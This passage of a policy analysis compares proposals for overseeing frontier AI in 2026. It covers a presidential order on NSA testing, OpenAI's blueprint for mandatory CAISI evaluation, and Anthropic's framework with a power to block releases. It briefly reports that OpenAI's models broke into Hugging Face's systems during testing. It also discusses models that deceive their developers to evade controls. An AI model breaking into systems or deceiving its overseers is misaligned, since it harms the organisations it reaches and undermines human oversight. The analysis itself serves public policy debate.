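Some commentators support the order because they dislike the alternative. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, called it better than the "current informal approach" in comments quoted in *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. His point is strong after the GPT-5.6 talks, since even a weak procedure could give companies more certainty than private negotiations with cabinet secretaries. But that depends on the government using the procedure, and nothing in the order stops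 officials from returning to private pressure or export controls when they dislike a result.

### Secret criteria and weak incentives

The most detailed critique is *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, an October 2026 Federation of American Scientists memo by Mingyan (Iris) Liu. She objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The agency could wrongly designate a harmless model, delaying its release for no benefit, or miss a dangerous one. Developers cannot see what the tests measure or whether the NSA applies them equally to their competitors. Liu thinks some developers may decide that taking part is not worth the time.

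Liu is concerned that, although the NSA is independent of the developers, the testing would involve nobody independent of the NSA. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, run the tests in secure facilities and report each model as above the threshold, below it or undetermined. The NSA's director would still make the final decision. The government already divides the work this way for cloud computing services: outside assessors examine security, and a federal official decides whether to accept the risk.

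The Federation of American Scientists memo estimates that the centres could carry out 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first. The programme would cost $30–75 million in its first year and $20–50 million annually after that, or very roughly $0.7 million to $3.3 million per evaluation. That is affordable for a government and overlaps with what Brundage and colleagues expect private audits to cost. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors the proposed centres, so they would be freer of commercial pressure than of government pressure. Liu accepts that they are "not perfectly insulated". She chose them over CAISI because CAISI's budget is very limited and the order keeps authority with national security agencies.

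The memo also criticises the order for giving no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access to a powerful model is a commercial advantage, and officials could give it to firms they already know. Liu cites a cyber defence partnership that CISA set up in 2021 without clear membership rules. Its first members were mostly large technology and security companies. She wants NIST to publish criteria after a public consultation, including whether a firm can protect the model and how its access would benefit the public. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the order a step in the right direction but fears that officials could use the same discretion against companies in conflict with the administration.

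Other critics focus on the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). An analysis in Tech Policy Press compares the order with drug approval and vehicle safety, where regulators publish criteria, invite comments or keep records that courts and journalists can eventually examine.

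The test questions should stay secret because developers could train their models on any that became public, but this does not justify hiding who is covered. Another article in Tech Policy Press proposes keeping the benchmarks classified while publishing a simple measure of computation or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. The government already screens chip exports in a similar way, using public figures such as processor speed. A public screen would miss some models, but the NSA could still examine those on other grounds.

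### What happens to a model that fails

In the hypothetical case of a model that fails a biological-risk test two weeks before launch, the five enforcement questions have these answers.

1. Is the model covered? It is not covered by the order on the basis of this result, because the order's threshold depends on hacking ability. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes the wider complaint that the framework seems to leave out many of the main safety concerns. CAISI could test for biological risk under its own agreements.
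2. Does the evaluator get access? It does if the developer consents. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline, or if the review is too short to find the danger. Neither the NSA nor CAISI can use the order to demand a model.
3. Is the finding reliable? A classified result may be sound, but other scientists cannot repeat the test or look for errors. CAISI's unclassified work is easier to check if the centre publishes its methods and results.
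4. Who may act on it? The order gives nobody the power to delay the launch. The Commerce Department might restrict foreign access, and senior officials might press the company to wait, but no published rule ties either step to a failed test. A separate draft order for a supervised industry body has stalled.
5. Does the penalty change conduct? The order contains no penalty, though some state laws carry their own. The threat of a shutdown like Anthropic's is a strong incentive to cooperate with the government, but a developer cannot know in advance which test result would trigger one.

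## OpenAI's proposal: mandatory testing without a veto, and a US-led international forum

On 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, OpenAI proposed making such tests compulsory. Its blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), calls for a federal law requiring developers to submit the most capable models to CAISI for evaluation before release. CAISI could report a danger and recommend a remedy, but the developer would still decide whether to launch.

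Besides hacking, the blueprint covers biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control over AI, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors. It has no sector rules for hospitals, banks or airlines. The international part was only a sketch in June, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expanded it in July.

### A federal law built from state laws

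OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism": states pass similar laws first, Congress adopts their common core for the whole country, and the federal law then preempts (displaces) state laws on the same risks. The state laws that serve as models are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which all require frontier developers to disclose how they manage severe risks.

Under the federal version, developers would evaluate severe risks, publish a safety framework, report critical incidents involving deployed models, and secure the parameters of unreleased models. They could not retaliate against whistleblowers. Large developers would also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they were complying with these rules and their own safety frameworks. Companies that broke the rules would face "enforceable consequences", but the blueprint does not suggest amounts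 for fines.

Developers above a certain capability threshold would also undergo periodic technical assessments by private organisations certified by CAISI. The assessors would examine the technology more than the paperwork, including progress towards recursive self-improvement and the powerful models a company uses internally, and would report to CAISI. This would give the government a view of internal deployment, which Trump's order does not.

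OpenAI argues that no single company should decide how fast AI advances, and that only the federal government has the classified intelligence and secure computers needed to test for the worst dangers. Lehane (2026), its chief global affairs officer, adds in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that differing state laws would take resources away from safety, especially at small companies. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument, since one federal law would be cheaper to follow than many state laws.

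### From submission to release

The testing duty would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. After that, a release would go through these steps:

1. The developer gives CAISI any model that is capable enough to be covered. The blueprint leaves the threshold for lawmakers to set.
2. CAISI tests what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, and judges the risk of the system in the form the public will use. It must finish by a deadline set in law.
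3. CAISI reports its findings and recommends any changes.
4. The developer decides whether to release the model, change it or hold it back.
5. The developer publishes the findings and explains how it responded.
6. If the developer later updates the model, it returns to CAISI only if the new version crosses a threshold for re-evaluation.

The developer may share the model with other outside testers before or during CAISI's review. OpenAI does not want a "single institutional gatekeeper", and it worries that a slow review would discourage developers from releasing models in small steps and learning from each step.

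### When CAISI finds a danger

If the hypothetical model failed its biological-risk test, CAISI might recommend stronger filters and a month's delay. The developer could refuse and launch on schedule, but it would have to publish the finding and its reasons for refusing. The blueprint does not specify whether it must publish them before the launch, and this timing would matter most for an open-weight model.

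*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, gives the most detailed critique, examining the blueprint provision by provision. Khan describes CAISI's role as closer to that of a well-funded government test team with a disclosure rule than to that of a regulator that can block a release. She considers this workable for most risks and sees legitimate value in not placing a single government censor between a company and its customers. But she thinks the design is weakest for catastrophes, because neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo one.

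Liability is supposed to give the findings some force. OpenAI wants the law to preserve accountability for severe harm and to offer no "blanket safe harbors", so companies could not gain complete immunity by following the rules. Khan objects that this is "a stance rather than a standard". If someone used the model to cause an outbreak, a court would need to know whether the developer was liable for any severe harm or only if it had been careless, who could sue, and whether complying with the federal rules was a defence. CAISI's report could still help the victims, since a developer that had read it would struggle to claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

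The government might also step in without a formal veto. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected that if a test result was alarming enough, national security officials would act whether or not the law authorised them to, and the major developers would cooperate. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic's models on 12 June fits that prediction. But the decision to intervene would then depend on which officials were in office.

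Dean Ball, who co-wrote the paper on regulating companies instead of models, called the proposal reasonable. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency is less likely to turn into licensing than the secret process in Trump's order.

### When CAISI misses the deadline

If CAISI lacked the staff or equipment to finish in time, the developer could release the model without penalty. How often this happened would depend on the number of test teams and on when the models arrived.

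In an illustrative case, five developers each release four covered models a year, or 20 in total, and CAISI has two teams to evaluate them. Each evaluation takes one team five weeks, and each team works 50 weeks a year, so the two teams can complete 20 evaluations a year. The legal deadline is eight weeks after submission.

If the submissions are evenly spaced, CAISI finishes every evaluation on time. But launches can also come close together, as Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's did in the spring of 2025. If all five developers submit a model in the same week, the queue looks like this:

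| Models | Testing starts | Testing ends | Progress at the eight-week deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Immediately | Week 5 | Complete |
| C and D | After 5 weeks | Week 10 | Three of the five weeks done |
| E | After 10 weeks | Week 15 | Not started |

Three of the five models could go on sale before their evaluations are finished, even though CAISI has enough staff for the year's total workload. Finishing all five on time would take five teams, which could complete 50 evaluations a year when only 20 are needed. If each developer released six models a year instead of four, two teams would fall at least ten evaluations short even if the releases were perfectly spaced.

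Khan points out that this rule weakens the evaluation most when CAISI is busiest. She suggests giving CAISI a time-limited extension instead of letting the model go on sale automatically. In the example, a two-week extension would be enough for models C and D, but model E would need seven weeks. OpenAI could fairly reply that repeated extensions would amount to a veto, since CAISI could block a model by never finishing its evaluation. A single fixed-length extension would avoid that, provided Congress also funded enough teams.

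The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not been through a recognised safety evaluation. This gives developers some reason to wait for testing to finish, because a company that launched after a missed deadline might lose government customers until then. However, OpenAI's wording requires only that an evaluation took place, whatever the result.

CAISI is far from having this capacity. *What Should Be Done*, an essay in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, says senior officials fired a new CAISI director within days of his appointment. The remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed Anthropic's Mythos models.

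A draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year, according to Khan. That looks like enough for the tests themselves, since estimates in the Federation of American Scientists memo imply that 20 evaluations would cost roughly $14 million to $66 million. Khan expects it to be harder to hire experts whom AI companies can pay far more, and to build classified computing facilities.

Even a well-staffed evaluator may have to stop work, as AISI did after its July incident. Under OpenAI's rule, a similar pause at CAISI would let developers release models without the most important tests once the deadline passed.

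### Undefined terms and missing measurements

The duties to evaluate models, protect whistleblowers and pay for harm all depend on the phrase "severe risk", but the blueprint does not define it or "critical safety incident". Khan compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

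There is no accepted test for progress towards recursive self-improvement, or for the risk that humans lose control of a model. OpenAI acknowledges the first gap and wants CAISI to develop methods with developers, academics and other governments. This is sensible, because the companies have most of the data and expertise. But if developers help choose the benchmark and also supply the measurements, they can influence what counts as dangerous without any change to the law. Khan would let developers contribute, but CAISI would publish the methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say.

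The yearly audits have a related weakness, because the developer would hire and pay the auditor, who would mainly check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework. The developer could also redact its public reports to protect security and trade secrets, and Khan thinks those categories are broad enough to hide almost anything. She proposes that the developer file an unredacted copy with a regulator.

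Khan also asks why the government should build a new industry of private assessors for "roughly five" frontier developers. Certified private assessors make sense when there are too many assessments for officials to handle. With so few companies, government staff might start sooner and be more independent, because the developers would not be paying them. She accepts that a mix of government and private assessors may be better if the number of model versions grows.

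### Switching off state law too early

Khan's greatest concern is that Congress will displace state law before it has finished building a capable testing agency. A federal bill can displace state law the day it takes effect, but building the agency takes years. California's SB 53 is already in force, with its own definitions and penalties. If federal law displaced it while CAISI was still hiring staff and designing tests, developers would face weaker oversight than they do now.

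OpenAI partly anticipates this problem in its blueprint. It would introduce CAISI's responsibilities gradually, and wants Congress to displace state laws only once the federal framework is "in place". But "in place" could mean either that the law has passed or that CAISI is actually testing models. Congress could remove the ambiguity by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement is operating. Some duties, such as publishing a safety framework, could move to federal law almost immediately because the state laws already provide a template.

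Congress would also have to decide which state laws to displace. OpenAI would displace those that address "the same frontier safety risks". Khan expects years of lawsuits over where frontier safety ends and consumer protection begins. Mowshowitz would accept displacing state rules on specific duties, such as audits and transparency, if the federal versions had real penalties. He opposes giving up state authority over frontier risk as a whole, because Congress might never act again and the states could no longer fill the gap. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, was similarly wary.

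### From an "IAEA for AI" to a forum

Altman had been calling for an international body since at least February, when he said at the AI Impact Summit in India that the world might need "something like an IAEA" (International Atomic Energy Agency) for AI, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He particularly wanted it to respond quickly when circumstances changed. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that in June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that one goal of an international organisation should be to let the world slow frontier development when safety needs time to catch up.

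On 17 June, Altman raised the idea of a standards-setting forum at a lunch with G7 leaders in Évian, France. The guests included Trump and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), an OpenAI official said that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators and which he once chaired. Altman urged the leaders not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine". Lehane told reporters that countries and companies were uniting behind the idea, but the leaders did not create an institution at the lunch.

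Altman gave more detail on the proposal in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the US-led forum would bring together government representatives, independent technical experts and others. It would set accepted standards, analyse models' capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Altman also described it as a check on developers and on commercial pressure to race.

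OpenAI has pursued model certification separately from these functions. In June, it helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria that independent assessors can check, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. National institutes such as CAISI could then accept each other's evidence.

### Access as a reward

The main incentive for governments to join would be access to the best models. This argument was effective in June because the US government had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days before the lunch. Lehane said he hoped common standards would help ensure "ongoing and continued access" to frontier models. A country worried about another sudden cut-off might accept shared rules in exchange for more dependable access.

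Developers would have easier access to markets, since one set of test results could serve several countries. A smaller developer might be able to enter a market it could not otherwise afford to enter.

These incentives don't fully support Altman's claim that the forum could restrain the developers. Losing access to OpenAI's models would hurt a country that depends on them, but it would not hurt OpenAI if OpenAI broke the rules. To discipline a developer, member governments would have to keep its models out of their markets or punish it under national law, and Altman did not specify who would do this. Access to OpenAI's models also becomes less valuable as other models catch up. The best open-weight models are only months behind, so a country outside the forum could still use fairly recent technology.

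Compliance would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can physically examine an aircraft or a uranium enrichment plant, as SiliconANGLE notes, but developers train frontier models in data centres that outsiders can barely see into. A company could appear to follow the forum's rules while secretly training a more dangerous model. The periodic assessments in OpenAI's blueprint might reveal this in the United States, but every other country with a frontier developer would need similar assessments.

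### Making the standards enforceable

On the day Altman's article appeared, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) called the companies' offer self-serving but worth accepting if governments and civil society help write the standards and countries enforce them.

OpenAI's proposal draws its examples of international bodies from finance. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989, sets standards against money laundering, and countries that fall short risk being blacklisted. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets rules on how much capital banks must hold, and national regulators enforce them. Neither body can fine a bank, but ignoring their standards has serious consequences. OpenAI's forum could work the same way if governments agreed in advance what would happen to a developer or country that broke the rules.

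Brookings also wants the standards to cover business conduct, including fair access to computing power for smaller firms and audits of how the large companies treat competitors. It argues that purely technical standards would spare the companies conflicting national rules but only appear to hold them accountable. The wider scope would address the concentration of power that Altman warns about, but it would probably slow agreement, since governments that all fear AI-designed viruses may disagree about competition policy.

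### OpenAI's position since September

OpenAI moved towards stronger rules in September, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. The June blueprint required reports only on incidents involving deployed models, so it would probably not have covered the break-in. On 9 September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that if a model under development or evaluation breaks through an organisation's security and materially accesses or damages its protected systems or confidential information, the developer should have to notify that organisation promptly.

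Lehane also gave more support to the states. In July he had warned them against "mission creep" and highly technical reviews. OpenAI now endorsed four California bills, including one to designate independent organisations to assess AI risks, and said it had reconsidered some of them after a recent jump in capabilities. It still preferred federal rules and wanted Congress to act before it adjourned. The concern about timing remains because Lehane promised to support state legislation "until Congress acts", which could be years before CAISI is ready.

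In the same article, OpenAI offered to develop voluntary standards with other developers immediately. The June blueprint had asked for legal certainty that companies could share safety information, which Khan interprets as a request for protection from antitrust law. She notes precedent for letting competitors share technical details of cyberattacks. Letting them agree on capability thresholds or release practices is riskier, because they could use those discussions to limit competition.

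OpenAI published a plan for global standards on 21 September. It would build on the existing network of national AI institutes and run the work through CAISI and industry bodies (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*). The standards would cover how to measure AI's role in AI research, when human reviewers must step in, and how to classify and report incidents. According to *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026), the incident rules would apply to testing as well as real-world use.

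OpenAI said the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to put them into law. This is compatible with the blueprint, since Congress could still make CAISI's evaluation compulsory for American developers. But developers in a country that didn't adopt the standards would have no new duties, the weakness Brookings wanted the G7 to fix.

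Two days later, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable. He asked for common standards on testing, risk assessment and human oversight so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He also said that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again. That promise leaves the decision with OpenAI, whereas the blueprint argues that no single company should set the pace.

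Trump is a more immediate obstacle. He said that the United States "rejects" global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). OpenAI's plan depends on American leadership, though his administration might accept its voluntary technical standards more readily than a body with powers of its own. US and Chinese officials had also just discussed a narrower arrangement, under which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

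OpenAI has since proposed checks earlier than release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* kept the call for evaluations before release, added cybersecurity proposals and promised more on "pacing the frontier". On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Somebody would have to enforce such a limit on a developer that disagreed, but the June blueprint gives CAISI no power to do so.

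## Anthropic's proposal: an agency that can block a release

On 10 June 2026, eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that frontier models should go through testing and auditing as aircraft do. He proposed that the government block or reverse the release of any that fall short, a power OpenAI would withhold from it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

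In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues outright for a power to block releases. In the accompanying policy paper, the *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) recommends that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous releases, but gives lawmakers a range of options and suggests they could start with a lighter version. The company wrote the paper mainly for the US federal government and leaves open which agency would be in charge.

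### Who would have to comply

A developer is covered if it builds models that take more than 10^25 operations to train and also passes one of two financial tests. It must either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The training threshold matches the EU's and is a tenth of California's. Three invented developers show how the tests combine:

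| Developer | Largest training run (operations) | Yearly AI revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate, a large chatbot company | 3 × 10^26 | $8 billion | $6 billion | Yes |
| Larkspur, a start-up that releases open-weight models | 4 × 10^25 | $60 million | $700 million | No, it fails both financial tests |
| Kestrel, a software group with very efficient training methods | 8 × 10^24 | $2 billion | $3 billion | No, it fails the training test |

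Anthropic's proposal deliberately exempts small companies such as Larkspur. But Larkspur's model took four times the threshold amount of computation, and a model that can help someone grow a virus is just as dangerous when its developer earns little. The proposal does not cover Kestrel because it needs relatively little computation. California's 2024 bill would have missed o1-mini for the same reason. The EU's AI Act would presume that Larkspur's model poses systemic risk, and the spending trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested would catch Kestrel.

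Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computation over time, and suggests that lawmakers may later need a threshold based on capabilities. The agency would review the criteria at least once a year. An annual review could be too slow, given how quickly open-weight models catch up.

### Four risks

The framework covers biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up or worsen the other three. Anthropic chose these four risks because the harm could be severe and hard to reverse, and because frontier models could plausibly cause it soon.

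This leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, all of which OpenAI's blueprint covers. It also leaves out large-scale manipulation, which the European Commission counts as a systemic risk, and ordinary failures such as a hospital tool that ranks patients wrongly. Anthropic published a separate plan for job losses, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary on the company's website, would leave child safety and consumer protection to the states.

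The proposal has no sector rules for AI. In medicine, Amodei worries more that regulators will delay AI's benefits than that they will miss its risks. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European approval, and he expects AI to produce many more candidates. He wants drug regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept AI predictions of a drug's toxicity or best dose in place of some experiments.

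Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies with compatible safety rules rather than an international standards body. Its members would share advanced chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. Altman's forum would reward its members with access to models, whereas Amodei's coalition would offer mainly hardware, shared defence and trade. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the coalition could not stop a release either.

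The second half of the framework is about surviving an attack. Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen their orders and customers, and governments would stockpile reusable respirators for essential workers. The national cybersecurity agency would get money to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws, each in under seven days. These measures would help against models that the first half does not cover, such as Larkspur's.

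### Reports, certificates and reviews

A covered developer would have six recurring duties:

| Duty | When | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Kept up to date, with a named executive responsible | Public |
| System card, a document on one model's abilities and risks | At general release, if the model is materially more capable or less protected than earlier ones | Public |
| Risk report | At least every six months | Public, with redactions |
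| Certificate that the company followed its safety framework | Every year | Agency |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Agency |
| Independent review of the latest risk report | Regularly, starting within six months of the law's enactment | Public |

The risk report also has to cover internal models if they are substantially riskier than the ones on sale. Anthropic wants the public version to be detailed enough that a reader would reach about the same conclusion as someone who had seen everything. To check this, the evaluator would receive the unredacted report, use the company's most capable models and question its staff. It should then publish a review stating whether the redactions were justified and whether it disagrees with the company's estimate of each risk. The company could stop the evaluator from revealing trade secrets, but generally not from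 criticising the company.

This schedule lets a company release a model before the evaluator has reviewed it. Suppose Northgate publishes a risk report in January and releases a much stronger model in February. It has to publish a system card at release, but the next risk report may not appear until July, and the evaluator's review comes after that. The evaluator may look at the new model sooner, but the framework doesn't require Northgate to delay the launch until it has. An aircraft maker, by contrast, needs approval of a new design before it can deliver the aircraft to an airline.

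The definition of a critical incident is also fairly narrow. It covers stolen or maliciously altered model parameters, catastrophic harm, and loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, and the break-in happened during testing, so the company could have argued that it had nothing to report.

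### Evaluator shopping

The developer would normally choose the evaluator, so it could look for the one that demands the least and gives the most favorable assessment. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping". In a hypothetical example, five qualified evaluators have a 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 30% chance of reporting a serious problem with the same borderline model. If the developer knows their reputations and picks the most lenient, the chance of such a report is 30%. If the agency assigns one at random, the chance is 66%, the average of the five. If the agency disqualifies the most lenient evaluator before assigning one at random, the chance is 75%.

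Anthropic suggests combining such measures. The agency could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, then assign highly rated ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high. A common industry fund or the government could pay the evaluators, so that no single developer could reward a favourable report with another contract. Evaluators would also declare shareholdings and other conflicts of interest, and might have to wait before taking a job with a company they had reviewed.

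There is good evidence from another field that this can work. In Gujarat, in western India, industrial plants used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment there, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). In the treatment group, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central pool and faced spot checks on their readings. They were 80% less likely than auditors under the old system to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

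The spot checks are the hard part to copy. An inspector can measure the smoke from the same chimney again, but nobody can easily check an estimate of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. A rating based on published reasoning might therefore favour evaluators who write well over those who are right. Random assignment also needs a pool of competent evaluators, and few organisations can test for both biological and hacking risks. The industry would still be paying through a common fund, which is a bigger problem when it also runs the body that sets the rules.

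Anthropic considers a government evaluator ideal and thinks one might eventually replace private evaluators. Khan made a similar suggestion about OpenAI's plan because there are so few developers to examine.

### When the agency could act

Under any version of the plan, the agency could seek civil penalties from a developer that skipped a required evaluation, failed to publish a safety framework or did not report an incident. Penalties would increase with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue, but Anthropic proposes no figures. The law would also prohibit intentionally false safety statements and protect whistleblowers.

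The power to block is a separate set of options. An agency would read the published documents and look for one of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published a required system card, risk report or independent evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not qualified or not sufficiently disinterested.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards on.

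The agency could then seek a fine for releasing an inadequately protected model, or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could require the developer to restrict a model already in use.

Anthropic also proposes limits on these remedies, and lawmakers could choose among them. One would require the agency to sue for a remedy instead of imposing it directly. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency might get a temporary order that would lapse unless a court upheld it. Another limit would let the agency act only on the four violations, never on its own assessment of the risk. The agency would also have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could challenge a remedy in court on a fast schedule.

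The most important limit is the ban on the agency using its own assessment. If government scientists found a danger that the evaluator had missed, the agency could not rely on their finding. It could only argue that the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time. That gives officials an incentive to attack the evaluator when their real concern is the model. Anthropic would like a government office to become the evaluator. That office's findings would then count, and the ban would protect developers only if the office were independent of the agency.

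In the hypothetical case, a model fails a biological-risk test two weeks before launch. The evaluator's finding fits the fourth violation fairly well, because the model gave dangerous help even with its safeguards on. But the violation concerns models "as deployed", and this one has not been deployed yet. On a literal reading, the agency could punish the developer after the launch and hold back its next model, but could not stop this launch. Amodei clearly wants more than that, so a law based on the framework would have to state that a finding about an unreleased model is enough to block its release.

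### The leaked bill

Anthropic's draft bill to turn the framework into law was weaker than the framework itself. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, after the company had been showing it to members of Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model and prove its case there. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model.

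Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to weigh how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale. In the hypothetical case, the department would struggle to show that deaths were imminent if nobody was yet known to be planning an attack.

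The draft also dropped most of the protection against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. Evaluators would register with the department and certify themselves, and a developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on their findings. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. An evaluator that discovered an imminent risk would have 72 hours to warn the department. The department could not set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

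The October draft also differed from Anthropic's proposal on state law. In June Anthropic had written that Congress should not displace state law unless the federal regime at least matched the strongest measures in the framework. The draft would have replaced state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports with a weaker federal regime.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the framework's ideas into legislative language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that a draft bill need not contain everything its author wants, but objects that this one was a poor starting point for a compromise. Cimino also admitted that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

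Hashim thinks the draft shows a company trying to protect itself from an executive branch that had already targeted it. That would explain why the company put so many obstacles in the government's way. He also thinks the draft has good provisions on security and on automated AI research.

On 30 November, Amodei published five principles for AI legislation. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports that Amodei warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders have joined calls for a bill, but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

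### How well the aviation comparison holds

Amodei wants to model AI regulation on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves each new aircraft design and can ground aircraft already in service. Under this system, US passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major fatal crash.

But the FAA delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, who assess their company's designs on the government's behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees had this role while the company was developing the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

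The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated it was pointing too high. Boeing first designed it for rare high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to ordinary low-speed flight in 2016. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about this change. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017, and pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and in March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people. A House of Representatives committee concluded in September 2020 that Boeing had concealed information and that the FAA's oversight had been "grossly insufficient".

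Anthropic's framework avoids one of these weaknesses, because its evaluators could not have a financial interest in the developer. But it is more exposed to the risk that the regulator won't learn how much a system has changed, as happened when MCAS became more dangerous late in development. An AI developer would be the first to judge whether a new version was "materially more capable" and so needed a system card.

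The events between the two crashes are a bigger problem for the proposal, because they show that a power to block does little if the agency is reluctant to use it. In December 2018 FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency had the power to ground the aircraft but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when China and the EU had already acted.

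The FAA would have been even weaker under Anthropic's strictest limits. It could not have acted on the analysts' estimate, because an agency's own assessment of risk could not justify any action, and even after the second crash it would have had to go to court. Amodei's essay calls for a regulator like the one for aviation, but one option in the framework has much less authority than the FAA.

AI also lacks some of what makes aviation rules work. Aircraft engineers aim to keep the chance of a catastrophic system failure below about one in a billion per flight hour, and they have decades of data on how parts fail. Evaluators have no comparable figure for an AI model. Approval of Boeing's 737 MAX took about five years, while the leading AI model changes every few months. No agency could recall an open-weight model the way the FAA could ground every MAX in the United States.

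### Helping the leaders or empowering the state

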